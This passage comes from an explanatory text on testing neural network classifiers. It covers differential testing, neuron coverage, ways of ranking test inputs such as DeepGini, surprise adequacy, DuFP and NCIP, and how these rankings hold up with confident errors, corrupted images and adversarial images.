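Like the worst-case and probabilistic formulas, metamorphic tests miss consistent mistakes. When the answers differ, the model may be wrong only about the brightened copy. The tester has then found a weakness that may matter on a sunny day, but it isn't one of the 300 failures among the original images.

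### Comparing several networks

In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to several networks that perform the same task. If their outputs differ for an image with only one correct answer, at least one of the networks is wrong.

Suppose the company buys a second classifier, which also fails on 300 of the 10,000 images. If the two never fail on the same image, they disagree on 600 images. Labelling those takes 60 hours and reveals all 300 failures of the company's own network. If they instead give the same wrong answer on 150 images, they disagree on only 300. Labelling then takes 30 hours and reveals 150 of the company's failures, but misses the 150 on which both networks agree. This is still far better than random selection, which finds about 30 failures in 100 hours of labelling.

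Networks that learned from similar data may share weaknesses, so a second network is most useful when its training data come from a different source. Pei and colleagues consider shared mistakes a minor problem because developers mostly build and train their networks independently, but later evidence suggests otherwise. The pretrained waste classifiers all misclassified the same potato peel, and most of the language models failed the same version of a spatial puzzle.

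Disagreement can also be a false alarm. If a box lies in the middle of a wide road, one network may steer around it to the left and another to the right, and both would avoid it. Similarly, if a photograph contains both a dog and a person, two classifiers that can each give only one answer may give different answers that are both correct. The company should expect the readers to spend some of their time on such cases.

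DeepXplore doesn't wait for networks to disagree. It starts with an unlabelled image that they all put in the same class, c, picks one of the networks and changes the image to increase

(sum of the other networks' probabilities for c) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's probability for c) + λ₂ × (output of one inactive unit)

The first two terms push the chosen network's output away from the others' outputs. The third raises the output of a network unit that no earlier test has activated. The program calculates the gradient of the whole expression with respect to the pixels, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats until the networks disagree.

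Pei and colleagues tested three networks for each of five tasks, including driving and detecting malware. For each of the three networks trained on ImageNet, 2,000 starting photographs led to at least 1,969 disagreements. On average, the program found one in about a second on a laptop. The networks are old and small by current standards, but the method works for any networks whose gradients a tester can calculate.

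### Neuron coverage

The third term in DeepXplore's formula comes from an analogy with code coverage, the structural coverage that testers measure in ordinary software. Pei and colleagues showed that it is useless for networks by reaching 100% on all 15 of theirs with ten random inputs each. They therefore proposed counting the network's units, which researchers also call neurons:

neuron coverage = (units whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input) / (all units)

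A set of tests that pushes 9 of the toy network's 13 units above the threshold has a neuron coverage of 69%. When outputs were rescaled to between 0 and 1 and the threshold t was set to 0.75, the same ten inputs never covered more than 34% of the units, and in one large network they covered 0.3%.

Pei and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified classifier of faces and cars. One unit responds to noses and another to the colour red. Ordinary test pictures rarely activate both, so nobody would notice if the network mistook a clown's red nose for part of a car. The example shows why unusual combinations are important, but neuron coverage doesn't measure them. Pictures of an ordinary face and a red car activate the two units separately, so a test set containing both pictures achieves full coverage of these units without ever activating them together.

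Researchers have since proposed dozens of variants, which Guo and colleagues group by the part of the network they examine. Some of the best known are:

| Measure | What the tests have to do |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Reach each of k equal sections of the range that a unit's output had in training |
| Boundary coverage | Push a unit's output below or above that range |
| Top-k coverage | Make each unit one of the k most active in its layer at least once |
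| Combination coverage | Produce different on-and-off patterns in groups of units |
| Surprise coverage | Include inputs at every degree of difference from the training data, judged by the units' outputs |

For example, if a unit's output ranged from 0 to 2 during training and k = 4, each section is 0.5 wide. Test outputs of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.7 reach two of the four sections, so coverage is 50%. An output of 2.6 counts towards boundary coverage instead. Combination coverage comes closest to the clown example, but it takes a lot of computation. One of the digit networks that Pei and colleagues tested had only 268 units, which already form 35,778 pairs.

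### Does higher coverage find more failures?

The first sign of trouble was in DeepXplore's own results. In three experiments with handwritten digits, Pei and colleagues ran the search with and without the coverage term:

| Experiment | Disagreements without the term | Disagreements with it | Coverage without it, % | Coverage with it, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 69.4 | 70.6 |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 66.7 | 67.8 |
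| 3 | 734 | 658 | 68.9 | 70.2 |

Coverage rose by about one point, while the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues reply that the count is a poor measure, since many disagreements can have the same cause, and that the coverage term made the images more diverse. Their point about counting is fair, but they measured diversity by how much the pixels differed from the starting image. Their figures therefore show that the program changed the images more, not that it found more kinds of failure.

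Later researchers looked for a correlation between coverage and failures. Adding images to a test set can raise both coverage and the number of failures but can never lower either, so a fair comparison needs test sets of equal size. Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Yan and colleagues that used equal-sized sets with different shares of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage rose with the number of errors, but measures based on individual units' outputs did not.

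Adversarial examples can also make coverage seem better at revealing failures than it is. They often produce unusual neuron outputs as well as wrong answers, so adding them raises both coverage and the failure count. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites studies that found a positive correlation between coverage and failures when the tests included adversarial examples, but no significant one for natural images, which are what most products receive.

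Deliberately raising coverage can even do harm. *D-Score* (2023) summarises earlier experiments in which tests with higher neuron coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural and led the network to favour certain classes. DeepXplore reached 100% coverage on a large ImageNet network in 44 seconds, starting from 35 photographs, although it left out the last few layers, whose units are hard to activate. A developer could just as easily meet a coverage target without learning much about the product.

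Coverage may still help guide a search for defects. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* that coverage-guided searches find fewer defects than gradient-based adversarial searches. But when they retrained networks on the adversarial images, the defects found by the coverage-guided search remained. The two searches seem to find different defects, so a tester with enough computing time has a reason to run both.

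Guo and colleagues defend coverage testing in general. They acknowledge that doubts about the early measures slowed research in 2021, but argue that newer measures address those doubts by focusing on the units that matter most for a decision, or by comparing each test with the training data. They also stress that coverage is meant to encourage broad exploration of the network's behaviour, whereas an adversarial attack only has to cause an error. A test set can therefore contain many failures but cover only a narrow range of behaviour.

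The results for surprise coverage give this defence some support, but a 2025 study in the survey found that the correlations of several measures changed with the test set size, the dataset and the metamorphic relation. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from small networks. Of the 89 papers, 64 used the same collection of handwritten digits, and very few tested transformers. Guo and colleagues conclude that coverage measures should be tied more closely to what the tester wants to find out.

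The argument about breadth is the better one, but a tester can measure breadth more directly than with neuron coverage. Neuron coverage tends to rise as a test set includes more classes, at least when it starts with only a few. Counting the classes, or the listed operating conditions that the test set includes, gives the same information with less effort. If no test image shows fog at night, the tester knows what to photograph next, whereas finding that unit 4,817 has never exceeded 0.75 doesn't show what kind of picture is missing.

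## Ranking test inputs so that likely failures are labelled first

A coverage figure describes a whole set of tests, but the company in the worked example has to choose which 1,000 of its 10,000 images to label. A ranking method gives each image a score that should rise with the chance that the model gets it wrong. Researchers call this test input prioritisation.

The tester runs the network on all 10,000 images, scores each one, and gives them to the readers in order from the highest score until the budget runs out. At a hundredth of a second per image, the network takes less than two minutes, compared with 100 hours of reading, so even a slow ranking method adds little to the total time. The tester also doesn't have to fix the budget in advance, because readers who stop after 400 labels will still have looked at the 400 images with the highest scores.

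### Four scores based on the output probabilities

The simplest scores use only the list of probabilities that the network produces. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, treat this list as the contents of a bag. If the output is 90% dog and 10% bear, the bag holds nine dog tickets and one bear ticket. Someone draws a ticket, puts it back and draws again. The two draws agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so they disagree with probability 0.18. If the output is 50% dog and 50% bear, they disagree half of the time. The DeepGini score is this chance of disagreement:

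DeepGini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²)

It is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/N when all N classes are equally likely.

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compare DeepGini with three other scores that use the same probabilities:

highest-probability score = 1 − p(most likely class)

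margin score = 1 − (p(most likely class) − p(second most likely class))

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_N ln p_N)

Entropy comes from information theory and measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. Feng and colleagues illustrate DeepGini with four inputs and three classes. The table adds the other scores for the same inputs.

| Input | Output probabilities | DeepGini | Highest-probability score | Margin score | Entropy |
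|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.03 |
| B | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| C | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.54 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| D | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.64 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.05 |

All four scores rank the inputs in the order D, A, C, B. With only two classes, they always give the same order, because all four fall steadily as the probability p of the more likely class rises from 0.5 to 1. DeepGini equals 2p(1 − p), the highest-probability score equals 1 − p, and the margin score equals 2(1 − p); the fourth score is entropy.

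With three or more classes, the scores can rank inputs differently. For the outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the margin scores are 1.0 and 0.9, so the first input comes first. The other scores put the second input first. DeepGini gives 0.50 and 0.66, the highest-probability score gives 0.5 and 0.6, and entropy gives 0.69 and 1.09. Margin depends only on the gap between the top two classes, so it gives higher scores to inputs for which a small change could change the predicted class.

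If the probabilities were accurate, the network would be wrong on half of the inputs like the first and 60% of those like the second. The highest-probability score would then equal the chance of failure, and no other ranking based on the same probabilities could find more failures on average. DeepGini overstates the chance of failure for input A as 0.62 instead of 0.5, because it assumes the network picks a class at random according to the probabilities, when the network always picks the most likely one. Real networks are often overconfident, but this harms a ranking less than a stated probability, because a ranking depends only on the order of the scores.

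### Measuring how early the failures come up

Researchers usually compare rankings by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). If a ranking of n inputs puts the k failures at positions o₁ to o_k, then

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + o₂ + … + o_k) / (k × n) + 1 / (2n)

With ten inputs and failures at positions 1 and 4, the score is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20 = 0.80. The best possible ranking, with the failures at positions 1 and 2, scores 0.90, and the worst, with them at 9 and 10, scores 0.10. Random order gives 0.5 on average, whatever the failure rate.

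The best possible score is 1 − k/(2n), which is 0.985 for the company's 300 failures among 10,000 images. If half of the images were failures, it would be only 0.75. An APFD of 0.74 would then be almost perfect, but mediocre for the company. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by rescaling the score so that the worst possible order gets 0 and the best gets 1. On that scale, the 0.80 in the ten-input example becomes 0.875.

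APFD measures the whole ranking, but a tester with a fixed budget uses only the top. Suppose one ranking puts 240 of the company's 300 failures in the first 1,000 places, at position 500 on average, and the other 60 at around position 3,000. Another puts all 300 between positions 851 and 1,150. Both have an APFD of about 0.90, but with 1,000 labels the readers find 240 failures using the first ranking and only 150 using the second. Finding a failure with the first ranking takes an average of 25 minutes of reading, compared with 3 hours and 20 minutes for random selection.

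*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the number of failures a ranking finds within a labelling budget, divided by the most that any ranking could find within that budget. The two rankings score 0.8 and 0.5 on this measure.

### Coverage and distance from the training data

*FAST* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ranking methods that use only the network's output probabilities from those that use the units inside it. Coverage-based ranking belongs to the second group and comes from ordinary software testing, where it has two versions. Suppose test A runs statements 1 to 6 of a program, B runs statements 1 to 5, and C runs statements 7 and 8. Coverage-total ranking sorts the tests by how much code each one runs, which gives A, B, C. Coverage-additional ranking always picks the test that runs the most code that earlier tests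 haven't run, which gives A, C, B, because B adds nothing after A.

For a network, the tester counts units instead of statements, and both methods can fail to rank the inputs. Feng and colleagues found that 22 of 10,000 handwritten digits reached the same neuron coverage as the whole set, with a threshold of 0.75. After those 22, the coverage-additional method has no new coverage by which to rank the remaining images. Top-k coverage gives every image the same score, so the coverage-total method can't rank the images at all.

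Surprise coverage relies on a score called surprise adequacy, which measures how far the units' outputs for an input are from those for the training data. One version, as Weiss and Tonella define it, is

surprise = (distance to the nearest training example of the same class) / (distance from that example to the nearest training example of any other class)

"Same class" here means the class the network predicted. Suppose the network labels a picture "dog", the nearest training dog is 2 units away, and that training dog is 4 units from the nearest bear or human. The surprise is 2/4 = 0.5. If the picture were 6 units from the same training dog, the surprise would be 6/4 = 1.5. The tester can sort the images by surprise directly, or use surprise coverage, which favours variety over high scores and is a much worse way to rank.

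### Altered copies and learned rankings

If small changes to the network often change its answer to an image, the answer may be unreliable. Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019), in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, run the image through the network 50 times, switching off randomly chosen units each time (a technique called dropout), and measure how much the probabilities vary. Mutation-based methods make other changes to the network, the input or both.

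Some methods train a second model to rank the inputs. In PRIMA, this model uses how many altered versions of the network and the input change the answer. In TDPR, it uses how the network's output for each input changed during training. Both methods need already-labelled examples so that the ranking model can learn which patterns go with failures.

FAST, proposed by Chen and colleagues, keeps the simple scores but changes the probabilities. For each class, it identifies the internal features that contribute least to correct answers, sets them to zero and recomputes the output. Chen and colleagues argue that these features mostly add noise, which can make a wrong answer look certain.

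### Stability during training

Developers often save copies of a network's weights during training, called checkpoints. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, use them in a method called NCIP. It runs each input through 30 checkpoints and compares the results with the final network's output p:

instability = average over the checkpoints of ½ × Σ |p(class i) at the checkpoint − p(class i) at the end|

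Suppose the final network assigns a picture class probabilities of (0.8, 0.2), and three checkpoints assign it (0.8, 0.2), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). The checkpoints differ from the final network by 0, 0.2 and 0.5, so the instability is the average, about 0.23. NCIP puts this number and the margin score on a common scale and adds them.

NCIP is named after neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers, in which the internal features of each class bunch together and the classes spread out evenly. The method measures how evenly the class weights are spread at each checkpoint, then picks checkpoints that differ widely on this measure. Liu and colleagues expect shifts in the boundaries between classes to change the classifier's answers for difficult pictures but not for easy ones.

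### Between two classes, or unlike either

DuFP, a method by Li and colleagues, looks for two kinds of doubtful answers. The input may lie between two classes (ambiguity), or it may be unlike the training examples of the class the network chose (atypicality).

The method treats the outputs of the second-to-last layer as coordinates. For each class, it measures the distance r from the input to a nearby training example of that class. It doesn't use the very nearest one, which might be an oddity. In a clothing dataset with 6,000 training pictures per class, it uses roughly the seventh nearest. If the classes are equally large and there are d coordinates, then

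ambiguity = (r to the predicted class / r to its closest rival)^d

atypicality = constant × (r to the predicted class)^d

DuFP takes the logarithm of each, rescales both to run from 0 to 1 over the test set, and combines them:

score = 0.8 × ambiguity + 0.2 × atypicality

Suppose the network labels two pictures "dog". The first is 0.4 from the training dogs and 0.5 from the bears, a ratio of 0.8. The second is 0.9 from the dogs and 1.8 from the bears, a ratio of 0.5. The second picture is less ambiguous, but it is more than twice as far from the dogs. A photograph of a kettle might produce distances like the second picture's, and if the network gave "dog" a high probability, the photograph could be far down a list based on the simple scores.

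Li and colleagues chose the weight of 0.2 using a held-out part of the training data. For a dataset with 100 classes, the same procedure gave a weight of 0.01, so the ranking depends almost entirely on ambiguity.

The methods differ considerably in what the tester must have. The times below come from experiments by Liu and colleagues for NCIP and by Li and colleagues for the other methods.

| Method | What the tester needs besides the outputs | Time to rank one test set |
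|---|---|---|
| Four simple scores | Nothing | Under 0.1 seconds once the outputs exist |
| Coverage | Outputs of internal units | 4 seconds to over 100 hours |
| Surprise coverage | Outputs of internal units, training data | 14 seconds to over 10 hours |
| PRIMA | The network itself, labelled examples | 32 to 71 minutes |
| NCIP | Checkpoints from training | 7 seconds to 10 minutes |
| DuFP | Outputs of one internal layer, labelled training data | 11 seconds to 19 minutes |

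These times are short compared with 100 hours of reading, except for the slowest coverage and surprise methods. Access is the bigger obstacle, because a company that buys a classifier may receive neither the training data nor the checkpoints, and then it can use only the simple scores.

### Early tests of DeepGini

The results in this part come from test data similar to the training data. Corrupted and adversarial images are harder to rank and need separate tests.

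Feng and colleagues tested DeepGini on eight networks trained on four image collections, but their paper gives detailed ranking results for only one, a network with 258 units that classifies handwritten digits. On the rescaled APFD, DeepGini scored 0.984, while no coverage or surprise-coverage ranking exceeded 0.66.

Some of the low scores are odd. Top-k coverage scored 0.023, which is close to the reverse of a perfect ranking. But the method runs out of new units to cover after fewer than 100 images and should then order the rest arbitrarily, which would give a score of about 0.5. Seven other settings all scored 0.638 or 0.639, perhaps because their scores mostly reflect the order in which the leftover images were stored. The experiment is good evidence that DeepGini ranks digits well, but weaker evidence of how badly the alternatives perform.

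Ma and colleagues used images of clothing and small colour photographs because they considered handwritten digits too easy. The correlation with failure was roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in strength for both the highest probability and the dropout score, and below 0.08 for surprise adequacy. Even the better scores are therefore only moderate guides, and anyone who starts at the top of the list will still label many inputs that the model got right.

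### The replication by Weiss and Tonella

Feng and colleagues mentioned entropy as an alternative to DeepGini but did not test it. Weiss and Tonella tested it in a much larger experiment, for which they wrote their own code without consulting the original. They trained 32,200 networks, repeated each comparison with 100 separately trained networks, and tested 39 ranking methods on images of digits and clothing, small photographs, and film reviews.

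| Ranking method | Digits | Clothing | Photographs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Highest probability | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Margin | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Dropout, 200 runs per input | 0.97 | 0.84 | not tested | 0.60 |
| Surprise, sorted directly | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Best neuron coverage in the main results | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
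| Approximate best possible | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

These are ordinary APFDs, and the last row follows from the networks' accuracy. DeepGini again beat coverage and surprise, confirming the main finding of Feng and colleagues. But Weiss and Tonella found that the simpler scores did just as well, with no statistically significant difference between them and DeepGini. On the film reviews, which are either positive or negative, the four scores tied exactly, as expected from the algebra for two classes.

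The simple scores rank the photographs less well than the digits, but part of the gap in the raw figures comes from the photographs' higher failure rate. The networks misclassified about 31% of the photographs, so even a perfect ranking would score only 0.85. After rescaling to account for this, the simple scores reach about 0.80 on the photographs and 0.99 on the digits.

Top-k coverage scored 0.50 on the digits in this experiment, as expected from a method that orders nearly all the images arbitrarily. The 0.023 in the original experiment therefore looks like an artefact.

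### Whether newer methods do better

Li and colleagues compared DuFP with the four simple scores and eight newer methods, including FAST and PRIMA, on four image datasets and two text datasets. Three of the newer methods worked on only some of the networks. The table gives the APFD of the best simple score, the best newer method and DuFP on each dataset.

| Dataset | Best simple score | Best of the eight newer methods | DuFP | Best possible |
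|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.839 | 0.854 | 0.875 | 0.962 |
| Small photographs | 0.778 | 0.768 | 0.788 | 0.902 |
| House numbers | 0.888 | 0.889 | 0.909 | 0.977 |
| Larger photographs, 100 classes | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.874 | 0.944 |
| News articles | 0.851 | 0.848 | 0.863 | 0.967 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 0.908 | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.995 |

Five of the eight newer methods did not beat the best simple score on any dataset, and the other three each beat it on only one. DuFP beat the simple scores on all six datasets, although another method did slightly better than DuFP on the encyclopedia entries.

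In the company's pile of 10,000 images, raising APFD by 0.01 would move the average failure 100 places earlier, or ten hours of reading. DuFP beats the best simple score by 0.004 to 0.048, so the company would reach the average failure 4 to 48 hours sooner. But Li and colleagues used only one trained network per dataset. Networks that differ only in their random seed can behave quite differently, so the smallest leads might disappear with another seed.

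NCIP also did well when Liu and colleagues, who developed it, tested it on 14 combinations of dataset and network. They scored each ranking with RAUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for random order when failures are rare. NCIP had the highest score on 13 of the 14 combinations, but on only nine when they counted just the first 500 inputs.

One of these networks resembles the company's classifier, since it misclassified 446 of 10,000 small photographs. NCIP scored 0.952 on this network, compared with 0.942 for the best simple scores. That difference moves the average failure from about place 790 in the ranking to about place 690, while a perfect ranking would put it at place 224. The largest gain was on film reviews, where the score for a small language model rose from 0.725 to 0.844.

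The results a paper reports for its own method deserve some caution. Chen and colleagues report that FAST raised APFD by 3.19% on average over methods based on output probabilities. But in the DuFP paper's comparison, FAST scored below all four simple scores on every unshifted dataset. Jialuo Chen is an author of both the FAST and DuFP papers, which makes a poor reimplementation a less likely explanation. Neither the DuFP paper nor the NCIP paper tests the other's method.

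The results for surprise adequacy also conflict, but mostly because researchers use it differently. In the DuFP comparison, its scores on unshifted data are mostly between 0.49 and 0.62, little better than random. Li and colleagues had converted surprise into surprise coverage before ranking. Liu and colleagues ranked clothing images by surprise itself and obtained 0.885 and 0.893, compared with about 0.90 for the simple scores. Weiss and Tonella also found that sorting by surprise directly often works better. Ma and colleagues used surprise directly too but found almost no correlation, perhaps partly because they defined the distance differently.

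The highest-probability score is the sensible starting point for most testers, because it needs no extra computation and no other method has reliably beaten it across independent studies. DuFP is also worth trying for a developer who has the training data, and one who has kept the checkpoints can try NCIP. The possible gain justifies a few minutes of computing.

### Labelling road images at Hyundai

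Ranking can also help a company decide which images not to label. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and colleagues, 2020) studies a Hyundai network that assigns every pixel of a road image to a class such as vehicle, lane marking or road. To label such an image, a person has to colour in each object.

Hyundai's labelling costs are confidential, so Kim and colleagues used Google's published price of 87 cents for each object that one worker outlines. Labelling an image with five to ten objects costs $13 to $26 if three workers outline each object for reliability. One second of video has 24 frames, so labelling it costs roughly $300 to $600.

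The researchers ranked images by a faster version of surprise adequacy. For each class, the computer calculates the average μ of the internal outputs for training pixels and a matrix S that describes how those outputs vary together. A new pixel with internal outputs a then has

surprise = √((a − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − μ))

With a single internal output, a pixel's surprise is the number of standard deviations between that output and the average. The computer no longer had to compare each pixel with thousands of training pixels, so it processed about 55,000 pixels per second instead of 249. An image's surprise for a class is the average surprise over a sample of its pixels.

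A pixel-by-pixel answer is rarely just right or wrong, so Kim and colleagues measured the overlap between the network's answer and the label:

overlap score = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one area)

If the network marks 80 pixels as vehicle, a person marks 100, and 60 are in both sets, the score is 60/120 = 0.5. More surprising images tended to have lower scores, with correlations from −0.46 for lanes to −0.72 for the road surface.

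The researchers then worked out what would happen if Hyundai left the least surprising images unlabelled and assumed that the network was right about them. For vehicles, lanes and road markings, Hyundai could skip up to half of the images, and fewer than 5% of those skipped would have an overlap score below 0.5. This would save a lot of labelling, but whether 5% is acceptable depends on the purpose. That figure should also be compared with the share of poor results among all the images, which is the share to expect among images skipped at random. If the required overlap were higher than 0.5, more of the skipped images would fail.

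Kim and colleagues could calculate this trade-off only because they already had all the labels. Another company would need a pilot study before deciding how much labelling to skip. The ranking also showed that the most surprising images included complex shadows, several vehicles close together and strong headlights at night, so engineers can plan their next recordings around such conditions before paying for any labels.

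### When simulation time is the main cost

Tests in a driving simulator need no labels, but each scenario takes time to run. A score based on the network's outputs is little help, because the tester has to run the scenario to get them. The ranking has to use information the tester already has, such as the shape of the road and records of earlier runs.

Ali's doctoral thesis, *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, describes a method that divides roads into sections and compares them by both their geometry and how the car drove on them. It groups similar sections, then uses the groups to select and order the tests. If the car behaved the same way on ten similar left-hand bends, there is little reason to run all ten first.

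Ali tested the method on two driving systems that had learned by imitation. It cut the time needed to run the tests by up to 89% while keeping the majority of the scenarios that caused failures. It also found failures earlier than ordering the scenarios at random, by road shape alone or by driving behaviour alone. If a developer had 1,000 scenarios that took three minutes each, the method would at best select 110 of them and cut testing from 50 hours to 5.5. Those 110 might include little more than half of the failures, but 110 chosen at random would include only about 11%. Developers could therefore run the shorter list often during development and the full set before a release.

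A ranking based on one system's driving carried over only partly to the other system. In a separate experiment with more than 32,000 road scenarios, Ali found that results on the same roads often changed with a different driving system or simulator. A developer with a new system can start with an old ranking, but should replace it once the new system has its own driving records.

Scenarios also differ in length, whereas every label in the worked example takes six minutes. To find the most failures per hour, a tester should divide each scenario's estimated chance of failure by its running time. A ten-minute scenario with a 20% chance of failure works out to 2% per minute, and a one-minute scenario with a 5% chance works out to 5% per minute, so the shorter one should run first.

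## Where the ranking misses failures

A ranking saves labelling time only if the network's mistakes get higher scores than its correct answers. Some mistakes get low scores, and readers who work down the list until the budget runs out never reach them. Because the images at the bottom stay unlabelled, readers can't tell that they missed these mistakes.

### Confident errors

If a network's output for an image is (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), the DeepGini score is about 0.02, the highest-probability score is 0.01 and the margin score is 0.015. All three scores put the image at the end of the queue, even if the answer is wrong.

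A network can make such errors without being overconfident. Suppose the company's classifier gives 99% probability to its answers on 7,000 of the 10,000 images and less to the rest. If it is right about exactly 99% of the 7,000, it gets 70 wrong, almost a quarter of the 300 failures. Labeling the 1,000 least confident images would find none of those 70. Overconfidence adds more such errors, and the simple remedy for it, dividing all the raw scores by a constant, does little to improve the ranking. With two classes, the ranking stays the same because the leading class's margin shrinks by the same factor on every image.

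Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, tested what happens when a test set contains many confident errors. An earlier version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), describes the experiments. A search program made small changes, such as blur, noise or a different brightness, to ordinary test images until the network assigned more than 95% probability to a wrong answer (50% for a dataset with 100 classes). The researchers added enough of these images to enlarge each original test set by a tenth, then used each of eight ranking methods to choose that same number of images to label.

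Random selection found 9% of the added failures, as expected when about one image in 11 gets a label. DeepGini and the highest-probability score found essentially none. Surprise adequacy did no better than random selection. TestRank, which learns from labelled examples and the distances between images, found an average of 14% over ten networks, but most of that came from a single network.

DeepGini still found the ordinary failures after the images were added. Before the addition, it found about 107 of one digit network's 113 failures. With 1,000 confident errors added, it found about 110 failures. Its share of the possible total fell from 95% to 11% only because there were many more failures to find. A tester without the labels would have thought the ranking worked as well as before.

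The experiment shows that the simple scores can't find confident errors, but its images are artificial, so it doesn't measure how common these errors are in practice. A second network trained on different data may help, because two networks can disagree even when both are confident.

### Correct answers that look doubtful

Hu and colleagues also searched for images that the network only just classified correctly. For most datasets, the top probability had to be at most 50% (30% for the traffic signs), with the second class no more than one to five percentage points behind. Again they added as many of these images as there were labels. The table shows the failures each method found as a share of the maximum possible, averaged over the ten networks.

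| Method | Original images | With doubtful but correct images added |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| DeepGini | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Adaptive test selection (ATS) | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Dropout | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| PRIMA | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Random selection | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The highest-probability score was the best method on the original images, but its performance fell by 86.85%, the largest drop of any method, leaving it worse than random selection. ATS held up best. It selects images with different patterns among their three highest probabilities, so it doesn't only pick images whose top probabilities are nearly tied.

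In the company's case, 1,000 such images at the top of the list would take the readers 100 hours to check and reveal no failures. The readers would at least notice the problem after a day or two of confirming correct answers, and could then stop and try another method. They would have no such sign that they were missing confident errors.

### Corrupted images

Li and colleagues, who developed DuFP, ranked the inputs in clean, corrupted and attacked versions of their six datasets. The corrupted images have noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage, and the corrupted texts have typing errors and wrong words. The attacked sets are half clean inputs and half adversarial examples. They scored the rankings by APFD.

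| Dataset | DeepGini, clean | DeepGini, corrupted | DuFP, corrupted | DeepGini, attacked | DuFP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.837 | 0.548 | 0.559 | 0.516 | 0.668 |
| Small photographs | 0.772 | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.496 | 0.556 |
| House numbers | 0.887 | 0.878 | 0.900 | 0.503 | 0.658 |
| Larger photographs, 100 classes | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.866 | 0.843 | 0.851 |
| News articles | 0.851 | 0.732 | 0.748 | 0.758 | 0.765 |
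| Encyclopedia entries | 0.907 | 0.807 | 0.818 | 0.827 | 0.847 |

On the corrupted clothing images, DeepGini's score falls almost to 0.5, which is what a random order would get. DuFP, which has a separate term for images unlike the training data, does little better, and the best method reaches only 0.589.

A higher failure rate, which lowers the best possible APFD, can cause part of such a fall. The rescaled score corrects for this:

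0.5 + (APFD − 0.5) / (1 − failure rate)

A method can reach 0.589 only if at most 82% of the images fail. If 82% of the clothing images did fail, DeepGini's 0.548 becomes a respectable 0.77, but if half failed, it becomes only 0.60. The ranking saves little labour in either case. When 82% of the images are failures, people who label images at random already find about four failures in every five images.

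On the house numbers, by contrast, the drop was only 0.009. DuFP's score of 0.900 means that the network failed on at most 20% of the corrupted images, compared with 4.6% of the clean ones. So it still recognised most of the corrupted images, and its uncertainty remained informative. The same is true of the larger photographs, where it failed on at most 27%.

A likely reason for the difference is how unfamiliar the corruptions were. Street photographs of house numbers already vary in sharpness and lighting. The clothing pictures are tidy and nearly all the same way up, and the corrupted set follows Weiss and Tonella, who also rotated and mirrored them. The network may confidently classify an upside-down boot as something else. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that testers should worry most about conditions missing from the training data.

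The mix of images also affects the score. When Weiss and Tonella ranked clean and corrupted clothing pictures together, DeepGini scored 0.72. A method can raise its score on a mixed set by ranking corrupted images ahead of clean ones, even if it can't tell which of the corrupted ones failed. Dropout was slightly worse than DeepGini on clean digits but better on the mixed digits, at 0.91 against 0.88. The best method on clean data is therefore not always the best when some images are degraded, for example by fog.

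*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result: the ranking of 15 methods stayed much the same under five kinds of shift. Surprise adequacy came first on classification tasks, finding an average of 105 failures per 125 labels, compared with 59 for DeepGini.

That result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. In one test on film reviews, surprise found 610 failures with an average of 750 labels, and DeepGini found 356. DeepGini's figure is about what one would expect, because the least certain answers on a two-class task are close to 50–50. But if 81% of the answers that surprise selects are wrong, the developer could make the network more accurate just by reversing them. Such a high failure rate is possible, but Weiss and Tonella found surprise worse than DeepGini on film reviews,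 with and without corrupted text.

### Attacked images

Early experiments with adversarial examples made uncertainty scores look better than they were. Ma and colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.4 between uncertainty and error on real data, and 0.6 once they added adversarial images. Feng and colleagues also used adversarial images, and DeepGini scored over 0.98 on digits.

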